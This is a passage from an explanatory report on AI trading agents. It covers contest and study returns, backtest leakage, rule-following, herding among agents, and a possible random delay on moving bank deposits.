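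| Barton and colleagues, futures | 117 agents, one week in August 2026 | 15% made a profit | Human traders: 53% |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 6 models, ended November 3, 2025 | −59% to +22%; 4 lost money | None given |
| Alpha Arena, shares | 8 models, four two-week contests | About a third of the money lost; 6 profits in 32 results | None given |
| HKU Business School, currencies | Six weeks in 2026 | −15.1% to almost +10% | None given |

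The models' results look best in the falling market, where they lost less mainly because they kept more than half of their money out of shares. An owner could get much the same protection by leaving half her money in savings. In 2026, the best model's average return would have turned $10,000 into $10,810, compared with $11,210 for the index fund.

None of Wang's 91 runs, including some with real company names, had a statistically significant return from skill. When Wang replaced each stock an agent chose with a random one from the same industry, the results were about as good.

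The contests are much weaker evidence. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in a random setting typically ended 5.2 percentage points apart, so a two-week winner may just be lucky. Memecoin traders also paid a 2.3% fee on every swap, which would make almost any frequent trader lose money. The human traders are a more useful comparison for the futures fleet, but that comparison covers only a few days.

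Some tests have been more favourable to AI. *StockBench* (2025) found that most models beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4% over four months, with smaller falls along the way. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports profitable live trading, but one system's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.72% to +21.91% depending on which model it used. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, success in one market didn't carry over to others.

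*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a longer test from Tsinghua University, which covered Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026. The best model gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index, but another lost 24.2%, so an owner would have had to choose the right model in advance.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The account ran on fixed rules instead of its language models during that time, so the result is not evidence about AI judgement. The account also fell 26.8% from its peak at one point, compared with 6.3% for the fund.

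Tests on past markets can overstate a model's investing ability if its training data covers what happened. When given no market data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the movements of individual stocks in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The correlation fell to 0.25 for the period after its training data ended.

A small timing error can also make a losing trading rule look profitable. One of Wang's simple news-trading rules earned 0.32% per trade when it could trade at a day's closing price using headlines published after the market closed. With realistic timing, it lost 0.07% per trade.

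More capable models might do better, and Wang didn't test the strongest ones. Barton and colleagues compared three models, including Claude Fable 5, on 416 situations from their futures fleet and found no measurable difference in decision quality. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for a Qwen model. The comparison covered only seven days of crypto trading, so it can't rule out an advantage for more capable models in longer-term investing.

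### What assistants do well

AI traders are much better at following a clear rule than at choosing investments. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or risky, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points, and its largest drop from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. This is encouraging for rebalancing under a written policy, where the owner makes the judgement and the assistant carries it out.

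However, an instruction has to specify an action. Some agents in the futures fleet stated how far the price could move before they would lose their stake, but still took just as much risk. An automatic order that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, which was still not enough to make a profit.

The automatic orders meant to protect a position can fail for mundane reasons. In one 48-hour period, a software limit left 24 of 35 new positions without them. A broker should therefore accept a trade and its protective orders together or reject both.

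An assistant can also keep old instructions in its memory. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. So if the shop's owners change their policy from 60% shares to 40%, the software that checks each trade should read the new figure directly and not rely on the assistant's memory.

### When many assistants move money at once

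Many assistants may act alike because they share a model, read the same news or respond to the same interest rates. In the Reuters article, Suchitra Nair of the consulting firm Deloitte warns that agents reacting to the same signals could make a bank run more likely and faster.

The clearest evidence of herding comes from the memecoin fleet, where 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour on March 1. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings also rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks.

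Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a fleet that made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so the count is less alarming than it sounds. Ordinary investors' assistants would probably herd less, because these accounts all used the same model and had only twelve tokens to choose from.

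What agents see on the screen can push them in the same direction. The futures fleet's display listed the three contracts that had risen most, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed. A broker could reduce this effect by changing the display, without restricting trades.

It is less clear whether a mix of models would solve the problem. Models given identical instructions in one Alpha Arena contest traded at very different rates, with Grok making 158 trades and Qwen making 1,418. But in Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, models from four companies cut their average share in stocks from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, the average was only 42%. The replay gave every model the same summary of market conditions, which may have encouraged them to sell together. Their sales also couldn't affect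 the replayed prices.

The risk for bank deposits is still mostly a prediction. Mills warns that if agents kept moving savings to better rates, banks might have to pay more for funding and charge more for loans. Building societies and credit unions could have particular trouble because they depend heavily on deposits.

Suppose a building society holds £1 billion in savings, and one in five of its savers has an autonomous assistant (the share in Mills's survey who said they would use one). If these savers have average balances and a rival offers a slightly higher rate, their assistants could move £200 million out in a day.

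A random delay of up to six days would spread the withdrawals out at very little cost to each saver. Someone who moves £10,000 for an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest would earn £10 more a year, so an average wait of three days would cost her about 8p. But in a bank run, a saver with more than the insured amount could lose far more by waiting. She would have good reason to override the delay, so it would do more to slow rate-chasing than to stop a panic.
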